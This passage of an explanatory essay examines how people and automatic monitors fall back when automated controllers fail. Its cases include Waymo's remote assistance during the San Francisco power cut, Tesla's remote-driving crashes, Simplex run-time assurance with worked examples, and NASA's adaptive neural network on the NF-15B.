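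Switching off a faulty controller doesn't undo what it has already done. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots found the right remedy, but by then the aircraft was harder to fly than Boeing had assumed. A fallback that works at the first sign of trouble may fail a minute later, because a tired or overloaded person pulling on a heavy control can recover from fewer situations.

The NTSB relied on the preliminary accident reports and noted that training, design and pilots' experience could all have affected the outcome. One flight landed safely, so a crew could recover from the failure. But none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and even the crew that landed safely went through several cycles before recognising the fault. The agency recommended that manufacturers test how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure could produce, and that aircraft show pilots which action matters most.

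### The ironies of automation

One of Bainbridge's "ironies" is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. Better automation also gives operators less practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they step in, because something is wrong with the process. The most successful automated systems may therefore need, in Bainbridge's words, "the greatest investment in human operator training".

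Operators who rely on an automatic controller can gradually lose manual skill, especially in judging how hard to push a control and when. They then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They can also lose track of what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge wrote that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas many experiments give a driver seven seconds to take over.

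The driving studies support the second claim better than the first. Merat and colleagues' participants had all been driving for more than ten years and averaged about 27,000 miles a year. They had not forgotten how to steer, yet after six minutes of automation they needed more than half a minute to steer steadily again. Six minutes is far too short to measure how skill fades over a career, and Bainbridge's paper has no measurements of that either.

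The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 could illustrate both problems. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its pitot probes, which measure airspeed, became blocked. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic. The crew had received a series of fault messages, but French investigators concluded, according to the NTSB, that these did not help them diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages to the right procedure.

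That conclusion points to a problem of diagnosis, much like the one on the 737 MAX. A lack of practice at flying by hand may also have contributed, because a pilot who is unsure of both the instruments and the feel of the aircraft has trouble checking one against the other. We can't separate these causes from a single accident. That would require testing pilots with different amounts of recent manual flying on the same failure, with and without clear information about its cause.

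*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits Bainbridge's argument after three decades and finds that the ironies remain, even though technology has become faster and more reliable. It relies on reported cases, which can show that the problems still occur but not how often.

### When no person can steady the system

Practice can't solve the problem if the system moves faster than a person can react. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, which makes them more agile, and computers keep them level with constant small corrections. If those corrections stop, any deviation grows faster and faster. For example, if the nose is 1° off and the error doubles every 0.2 seconds, it will be 32° off one second later.

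Engineers can work out when manual control becomes impossible. In the simplest model, a deviation *x* grows at a rate λ, and the pilot pushes back in proportion to the deviation as it was τ seconds ago:

rate of change of *x* = λ*x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − τ)

The pilot chooses *k*, the strength of the push. If *k* is too small, the deviation keeps growing. If *k* is too large, the pilot keeps correcting an error that has already changed, and the aircraft swings back and forth more and more widely. A value of *k* that avoids both problems exists only if λτ is less than 1.

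A deviation growing at rate λ doubles in about 0.69/λ. A pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is quick for a person, therefore needs an aircraft whose deviations take more than about 0.21 seconds to double. Someone who could predict the motion perfectly might do better, but a person who has just taken over from a failing controller is unlikely to predict it well.

Switching to another controller takes less skill than flying by hand, but it still takes time. If someone pressed the switch after 0.69 seconds, the error would have grown from 1° to about 11° by the time the replacement took over. The replacement could recover only if it started within its own recoverable region. Software could do everything useful that the person does here, and do it sooner.

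Drilled responses can help in situations that fall between these cases and slow ones. Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with manual actions they had practised until they no longer had to think about them. This approach requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and it works only if the designers have foreseen the kinds of failure that can occur. If an emergency required more actions than anyone could perform in time, automation would have to do some of them.

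### What makes takeovers better

Drivers in experiments do improve, sometimes by enough to matter. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives the average effect of several changes on takeover time:

| Change | Faster by | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s | Six or more |
| Hands free instead of holding a device | 1.33 s | Six or more |
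| A request to take over instead of none | 0.58 s | Six or more |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| No other traffic | 0.49 s | Five or fewer |

A one-second improvement would save the driver approaching the lorry, who would brake after 1.72 seconds instead of 2.72 and stop with about 23 metres to spare. But the second attempt in these experiments often came minutes after the first, and sometimes in the same situation, so the improvement doesn't show how much drivers would remember months later or how well they would cope with a different fault. It also makes the overall average better than it would be for first attempts alone, because most of the studies tested each person more than once.

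With advance warning, people took over faster and had better control. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers who could predict when the automation would switch off steered more steadily after the first ten seconds or so and kept their eyes on the road more consistently. The team noted that switching automation off at regular intervals isn't a practical way to keep drivers alert.

Other reviews disagree about what else helps. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with 14.8% shorter times. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and found that giving drivers more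 information during a takeover had no effect on how well they took over. They also found that doing other tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that needed the same abilities as driving, such as sight.

The two reviews measured different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgency probably causes much of this, since people in danger both react faster and crash more, so the pattern doesn't mean that slowing drivers down would make them safer. But an alert that gets drivers to respond half a second sooner doesn't necessarily prevent accidents.

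People also differ in ways that a better alert won't change. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the strongest predictor of whether someone avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A carmaker can't choose its customers on this basis, but an airline or a space agency can select and train its crews.

Training works best for faults that somebody has anticipated, because a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that operators should learn general strategies and practise solving problems instead of memorising one response to each failure. Engineers can't list all of a learned controller's failures in advance, and the operator can't diagnose one by reading the weights. The most general strategy is to switch the controller off and operate the system by hand. Crews can practise that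 without knowing what will go wrong, but it helps only if the controller leaves the system in a state that a person can still steady.

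## Can people at a distance supply what the controller lacks?

A driver who has to take over at motorway speed may have less than three seconds. A car that has stopped because its software can't interpret the scene ahead can usually wait longer, and the person who helps it can be elsewhere. Companies that run driverless vehicles employ staff to help remotely, much as ground controllers worked out a procedure for Komarov and keystrokes for the Apollo 14 crew. The leading US operator is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

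### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, staff elsewhere give a vehicle information or instructions without steering it. Some of the most detailed descriptions are in letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's letter describes what happens when one of its cars needs help.

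When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for help, sometimes even if it could confidently go ahead. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent, a staff member who has passed a test for that kind of task. The agent answers a question or proposes a path, for example around an obstacle. The car's software checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect, then follows it, delays acting on it or rejects it. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

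The car's software keeps control throughout. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the vast majority of requests never need an answer because the software resolves them first. When an agent does reply, the average wait is "a matter of seconds".

This resembles the remedy Tereshkova described, except that the agent supplies a fact about the street, not a correction to the controller. Someone who can see that a road is closed can report it without knowing anything about a neural network's weights.

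### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes over a video link, so any delay in the link adds to the driver's reaction time. The fastest average reaction time in any of the takeover experiments was 0.69 seconds. If the picture takes 0.15 seconds to reach a driver who reacts that quickly, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to get back, the total delay is 0.99 seconds. In that time, the car travels about 4.4 metres at 10 mph and 29 metres at 65 mph.

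Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets staff drive its cars this way. Tesla told Markey in its letter that this is a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The remote driver can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 staff had used it only in training.

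Low speeds have not prevented crashes. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin, Texas, stopped at the side of a street and would not continue. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, as Electrek (2026) reported. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A third crash under remote control followed in Houston.

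Those three crashes are among the 22 that Tesla had reported for its automated cars. That is a large share if remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, though remote drivers take over when a car is already stuck in a difficult spot. Without the number of remote drives, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate.

### How much help do the cars need?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. The companies were more open about connection delay, the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and staff.

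| Company | One-way connection delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
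| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

The longer signal delay to Waymo's agents abroad, which Markey's office treats as a safety risk, would be a risk in remote driving but makes little difference when the car is stopped. If an answer takes five seconds, an extra tenth of a second in each direction lengthens the wait by 4%. A shortage of free agents can lengthen the wait by much more.

Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material because most resolve themselves and the number per mile keeps falling. That would be a reason to publish the number that agents answer rather than withhold both figures.

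Waymo's other numbers do put a ceiling on the amount of help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock amount to 11,760 hours a week:

11,760 × 3,600 / 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds per ride

So even if agents were never idle, the average ride received less than two minutes of human attention. The true figure is probably much lower, because agents need spare time to answer promptly and spend some of their working time checking whether cars are clean or dealing with the police after collisions.

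### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But sometimes a car sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for the reply.

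This worked for several hours. Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them that afternoon. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

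Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the long stops had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings, and Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. But the daily total includes the trouble-free afternoon, so the rate in the early evening could have been much higher.

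Sharing agents among thousands of cars works as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 agents each spend 30 seconds on a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If the fleet sends an average of 100 unrelated requests a minute, the count will typically vary by about 10, the square root of 100, and will almost never reach 140.

A power cut removes that protection, because a single event causes hundreds of cars to send the same request. If requests rise to 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car joining the queue waits more than four minutes, even though the load is only 14% above what the agents can handle. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, which may lead to more requests.

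This is compatible with Waymo's statement that its software resolves most requests by itself. Some cars at dark traffic signals were waiting for an agent's confirmation, and those are the requests that fill a queue.

Waymo also had too few people answering its telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It expects that many more went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

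Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account makes that distinction less clear. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and had not yet adjusted them to the size of the fleet. The cars behaved as designed, but the design relied on an agent being free to respond.

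Lost connections may have played a part too. The outage knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention cars losing contact.

Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its own ride service in the city completed every trip that day. Those cars had driver assistance and a human driver at the wheel who could look at a dark traffic signal and decide what to do.

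### One value for a whole fleet

Waymo made two changes to address the backlog. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. They can also mark a region as having no power, which gives every car there the missing context and reduces the number of requests.

With the second change, one person supplies a single fact as a parameter, which replaces hundreds of separate answers. This works because all the cars lacked the same piece of information. After an earthquake, one car might face rubble, another a burst water main and a third a police officer waving traffic the wrong way up a street, so no single value would be enough for all three.

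It also would not free cars that are blocking one another, as some did during the outage. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car separately.

Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the questioning, called for a workforce that could expand quickly in an emergency. The state has since set a 30-second deadline for companies to respond to first responders' calls, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks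 and Transit*.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that a car with an automated driving system asked a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

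Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the US. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and its US centres have a shorter delay. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors have detected, but when it sends a question because its own evidence is inconclusive, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

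The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. Asking for help reduces errors only where agents are more reliable than the software. If the software handles a certain situation correctly 99.9% of the time and agents are right 99% of the time, always following the agents' answers would produce ten times as many errors. As the cars improve, asking agents for confirmation could make them less safe, even where it once made them safer.

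### Faults that produce no request

Remote assistance can't correct an error if the car never sends a request. Waymo rejects a comparison between its agents and aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while its agents don't watch the cars. Ground controllers could spot the failed burn on Soyuz 1 themselves, but a Waymo agent would have nothing to act on until the car detected a problem.

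In another Waymo school bus incident, in Atlanta, a car stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the extended stop arm while children were getting off. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's angle. Whether the car requested help is not public, but software is unlikely to request help with a signal it has not detected.

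In December 2025, Waymo acknowledged that a software fault had contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Austin's school district counted five incidents in November, after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Engineers have to change the controller to fix a fault like this, and no agent can do that during a ride.

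The limit is easy to express. The share of the car's errors that remote assistance prevents is

*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

Here *a* is the chance that the car sends a request when it is about to make a mistake, *b* the chance that an answer arrives in time, *c* the chance that the answer is right, and *d* the chance that the car follows it. Suppose *b*, *c* and *d* are each 99%, but the car recognises only 60% of the situations it would get wrong. Assistance then prevents about 58% of its errors, and perfect staff could not raise that above 60%.

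A separate failure detector could send some of the missing requests, though it would add false alarms to the same queue. Companies could also pay people to watch the cars continuously, but those people would lose attention just as drivers who supervise automation do, and they would see any danger slightly later than someone in the car.

### One agent for 43 cars

Waymo declined to give San Francisco its ratio of remote staff to cars, but the figures it published in February 2026 work out to one agent on duty for about every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, so each agent covers somewhat fewer working cars. In spaceflight, many people supported each spacecraft. On Apollo 14, engineers in two cities spent hours on one faulty switch.

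Eyles knew the program he was altering. Waymo's agents learn about the software's concepts and capabilities in training, but their job is to interpret a street, which they can do in seconds because they don't have to diagnose the controller. Changing the software is the job of Waymo's engineers, who send their corrections as updates to thousands of cars.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a state bill, SB 1246, proposed at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, the 829 cars in the blackout area would have needed 277 people, about four times as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. That many people would probably have shortened the queue considerably, but most of them would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

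Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Keeping the February 2026 ratio of one agent on duty for every 43 cars would then take about 465 agents at once. With 70, there would be one for every 286 cars, and each car could receive only about 15% as much help.

Waymo expects the need for help per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly. That makes sense for problems that arise independently, but it could leave the company more exposed to those that affect many cars at once. If better software halves the everyday requests and Waymo halves the number of agents per car, half as many people will be available to answer the next time an event confuses every car at once.

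## What else can a learned controller fall back on?

A driverless car usually stands still while it waits for a remote agent. Many other machines can't stop to wait, and some go out of control before a person can react. These machines need a second controller to fall back on, and software that switches to it when necessary. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

An automatic backup can protect against a failing person as well as a failing program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw it and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could not control the student's aircraft. At about the third call, a program called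 Auto GCAS calculated that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known version of run-time assurance is the Simplex design, which engineers first devised so that they could test new controllers on critical systems. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler controller that engineers trust stands ready to replace it, and a run-time monitor chooses between them. At every time step, the monitor goes through the same sequence:

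1. It reads the state of the system and the advanced controller's next command.
2. It predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. It checks whether the trusted controller could still bring the system to safety from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it sends the trusted controller's command instead.

Write *x* for the current state, *u* for the advanced controller's command, *F*(*x*, *u*) for the predicted next state and *R* for the trusted controller's recoverable region. The monitor passes *u* on only if

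*F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*

If the system starts inside *R*, it stays there. Any command the monitor accepts leads to another state inside *R*, and when the monitor rejects one, the trusted controller takes over from a state it can handle. This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it applies to a network with 11,000 weights or 11 billion. It holds only if the prediction is right and the trusted controller performs as expected.

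The trusted controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about the Simplex design in general, and Auto GCAS is an extreme case. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a version in which nobody has to trust the second controller in advance, so it can even be a neural network. The second controller proposes an escape path at each step, and the monitor checks the path by simulating it. If a path fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

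### Stopping before a wall

A car that is two feet from a wall and doing 100 mph has not crashed yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no controller can save it. For a vehicle at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and brakes that slow it at a rate *b*, the recoverable region is every state in which

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

Suppose the vehicle is 14 metres from the wall, is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A faulty network keeps commanding it to speed up at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second.

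| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance left after 0.1 s more of the network | Distance then needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 14.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 12.99 m | 10.40 m | Network stays in control |
| 0.1 s | 12.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 11.96 m | 10.82 m | Network stays in control |
| 0.2 s | 11.96 m | 10.4 m/s | 10.91 m | 11.24 m | Monitor switches to the brakes |

The vehicle stops 1.14 metres from the wall. If a person started to react at the same point and took 0.69 seconds to brake, the fastest average in any of the driving experiments, the vehicle would travel another 7.2 metres before braking and hit the wall at about 28 km/h.

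The result also depends on the brakes. If the floor is wet and the vehicle slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at 3.5 metres per second, even though the monitor followed its rule. Designers can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes, but then the monitor will sometimes interrupt the network unnecessarily. A monitor designed for braking at 3 metres per second squared would keep a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second almost 17 metres from the wall, when 10 metres would be enough on a dry floor.

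Few real systems have a recoverable region that can be written in one line. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design around neural networks for two machines. The first was a pendulum balanced upright by a motor, with physics simple enough for the team to calculate a region from which the trusted controller could always recover. The second was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. No set of equations covered everything the rover might run into, so the team instead set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. On both machines, the switch prevented faults by the learned part.

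Another method is to simulate the recovery while the system is running. Auto GCAS does this by predicting the path of its pull-up and comparing it with a terrain map. Simulation handles changing conditions better, but it takes more computing power, and small errors grow as the prediction gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in recent designs. The checks that need the least computation tend to be over-cautious, and every method is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

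A monitor can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. In the last row of the table, cutting the network's commanded acceleration from 2 to about 0.5 metres per second squared would have kept the vehicle recoverable for one more step. That would have used up the whole margin, so the vehicle would then have had to brake as hard as it could. Practical filters therefore start adjusting commands earlier, which gives a smoother ride but requires more calculation.

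### A neural network on an F-15

NASA tested a learned controller with this kind of protection on a piloted F-15. In flights that began in 2006, a neural network added corrections to a conventional controller's pitch, roll and yaw commands. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Unlike InnoCube's controller, whose weights stay fixed in flight, it updated its weights 80 times a second.

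Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, set out how it worked. An onboard model calculated how a healthy F-15 would respond to the pilot. When the real aircraft responded differently, the network changed each weight *W* at the rate

−*G* × (error × input + *L* × |error| × *W*)

Here *G* sets the speed of learning, and the term with *L* pulls the weights back towards zero. The network ignored errors smaller than 120% of those on a healthy aircraft, so that it would not keep adjusting to trivial ones.

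This network had only seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Each weight multiplied a named quantity, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), so engineers could interpret each weight individually, which they can't do with InnoCube's weights.

The network ran on a single computer, while the aircraft's ordinary flight controls had four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that the main worry was a "hardover", a false command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The first defence was a set of limits. If any measurement went outside them, the flight computers dropped the network and returned to conventional control. Pilots could choose between two sets, which included these:

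| Measurement | Narrower limits | Wider limits |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Roll rate | 75° per second either way | 300° per second either way |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.5 g either way | 1 g either way |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

These limits failed in simulation. When the team inserted a nose-up hardover, the computers disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that it reached about 10.5 g. The monitor checked only whether the aircraft was currently within its limits, when it needed to check whether the aircraft could stay within them. A hardover in roll never tripped the limit on sideways acceleration.

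The team then added a monitor that checked the network's commands. The network could change its output at any speed within a window around the current command, but the window itself moved slowly. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, and the monitor capped it and stopped the network's learning. If that continued for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the computers stopped using the network. With this monitor, the nose-up hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

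In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that the new monitor never disengaged the network needlessly in normal flying but did disengage it a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. The pilots also had three ways to disengage it themselves.

### What the F-15 pilots thought

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft while the flight computers simulated damage. In one test, the computers made the aircraft less stable by moving the canards. In others, they locked the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst, to rate how easily they could hold position.

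| Simulated failure | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards make the aircraft less stable | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator locked in its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| Stabilator locked 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| Stabilator locked 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 sideways |

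The network helped with the canards, but with a locked stabilator it sometimes made the aircraft handle much worse for Pilot B. The aircraft rocked from side to side as the pilot's corrections fell out of step with its movements. Two pilots are too few to establish how large the effect was, especially as they were learning too. Pilot A rated the first locked stabilator a 5 without the network, then rated the same failure a 3 on a later flight.

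Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight, which fed roll into the pitch correction. When they set it to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal, but more of the unwanted pitching returned. Raising a different weight, in the roll network, fixed the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network had not raised this weight on its own because, even while the aircraft was rocking, the roll errors were too small for it to respond to.

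Engineers diagnosed this fault weight by weight, much as they could find a wrong sign in a conventional controller, but they did so after the flight, with recordings and a validated model. During the flight, the pilot still dealt with the fault by switching the network off.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe a redesigned network that learned from smaller errors and dropped an input that had tended to push some weights steadily upwards. With the stabilator locked in its normal position, the average rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. The largest error in roll rate during a series of banked turns fell from about 14° to 7° per second.

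Continued learning makes this kind of controller hard to certify by testing. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) reports that the network gave the aircraft a larger margin of stability after more severe canard failures, but that its weights kept changing as the pilot kept manoeuvring. A test result may therefore no longer apply a minute later. A monitor that checks each command doesn't need the weights to stay the same.

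The flights were easier than a real emergency in one important way. Switching off the network apparently also returned the pilots to a healthy aircraft, since Bomben and colleagues limited the size of the failures to avoid a violent jolt at the switch. If the aircraft were really damaged, the pilots would get back a conventional controller designed for an undamaged aircraft.

### The X-62A

Learned controllers have much more authority in the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, where they fly the whole aircraft, including in mock dogfights. In early tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they fought simulated opponents while staying inside the boundaries of real airspace. Engineers could swap flight software in minutes.

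A safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the AI. FlightGlobal reports that no safety pilot had to intervene "at any point" during dogfight trials run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls.

More recent flights have added harder tasks. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported on tests of missile-dodging software, again with pilots aboard who could switch it off. Lockheed Martin says in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* that its software controlled the aircraft directly in more than 100 test points. Its engineers reproduced the software's behaviour in simulation and sent updates to the aircraft within hours.

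In a later programme, HAVE HEAT, which included a flight on 16 April 2026, the controllers used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The Air Force also plans to fit a new radar, and the learned software could control it and process its raw data, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

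These totals count what the controllers did, so they don't show how often pilots intervened. Even if no pilot had stepped in during the 27 intercepts, the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as one in ten. Test pilots on short flights are also unusually good supervisors. They know the software is experimental, expect it to fail, and have practised taking over, so their record is weak evidence of how well someone who has watched a reliable autopilot for years would do.

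### Stopping as a fallback

A trusted controller needs a safe state to bring the system to. For a driverless car, this is usually a standstill. If the car detects a serious fault or can't work out how to continue, it slows down and stops, preferably at the side of the road. It can then wait for a remote agent, a technician or a tow truck.

A car needs a working controller until it has stopped. From 65 mph, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres, and during that time the fallback still needs brakes, steering, power and some knowledge of the road. Braking hard in the lane is simpler but may cause a collision from behind. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, as one did during the San Francisco power cut.

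Aeroplanes must keep moving to stay in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that they can circle as a fallback. At 120 metres per second and a 30° bank, an aeroplane completes a circle about 5 km across every two and a quarter minutes. Circling gives people time to think, but only while the fuel lasts and the aircraft can still fly, and a person or an automatic system must eventually land it. Helicopters and drones that can hover have more options because they can land on almost any flat ground.

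A spacecraft in a stable orbit can also wait, as Voskhod 2 and Soyuz 1 did after their automatic burns failed. InnoCube can wait even while tumbling. But once retrofire has slowed a spacecraft enough, it will come down whatever its controller does. The only fallback left is a simpler way to finish the descent, which has to be ready before the burn starts.

### Software or a person?

| | Automatic switch | Human takeover |
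|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fraction of a second | Seconds for an alert driver, and minutes or hours for a difficult diagnosis |
| Unforeseen faults | Any fault in the controller, if it pushes the system towards a limit that somebody has set | Any fault a person notices and has a way to correct |
| Proof of safety | Possible for the monitor and the trusted controller, under stated assumptions | Only by testing people |

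An automatic switch is clearly faster. Its coverage of unforeseen faults is harder to judge, because it can respond to a danger whatever the cause, but only if it checks for that danger. The monitor in the braking example would stop the vehicle whether the network had a bad weight, a software bug or an input unlike anything in training. But it would do nothing if the network drove at a safe speed to the wrong building. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin did not hit anything, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would not have intervened. A person watching the road could have recognised the stop arm.

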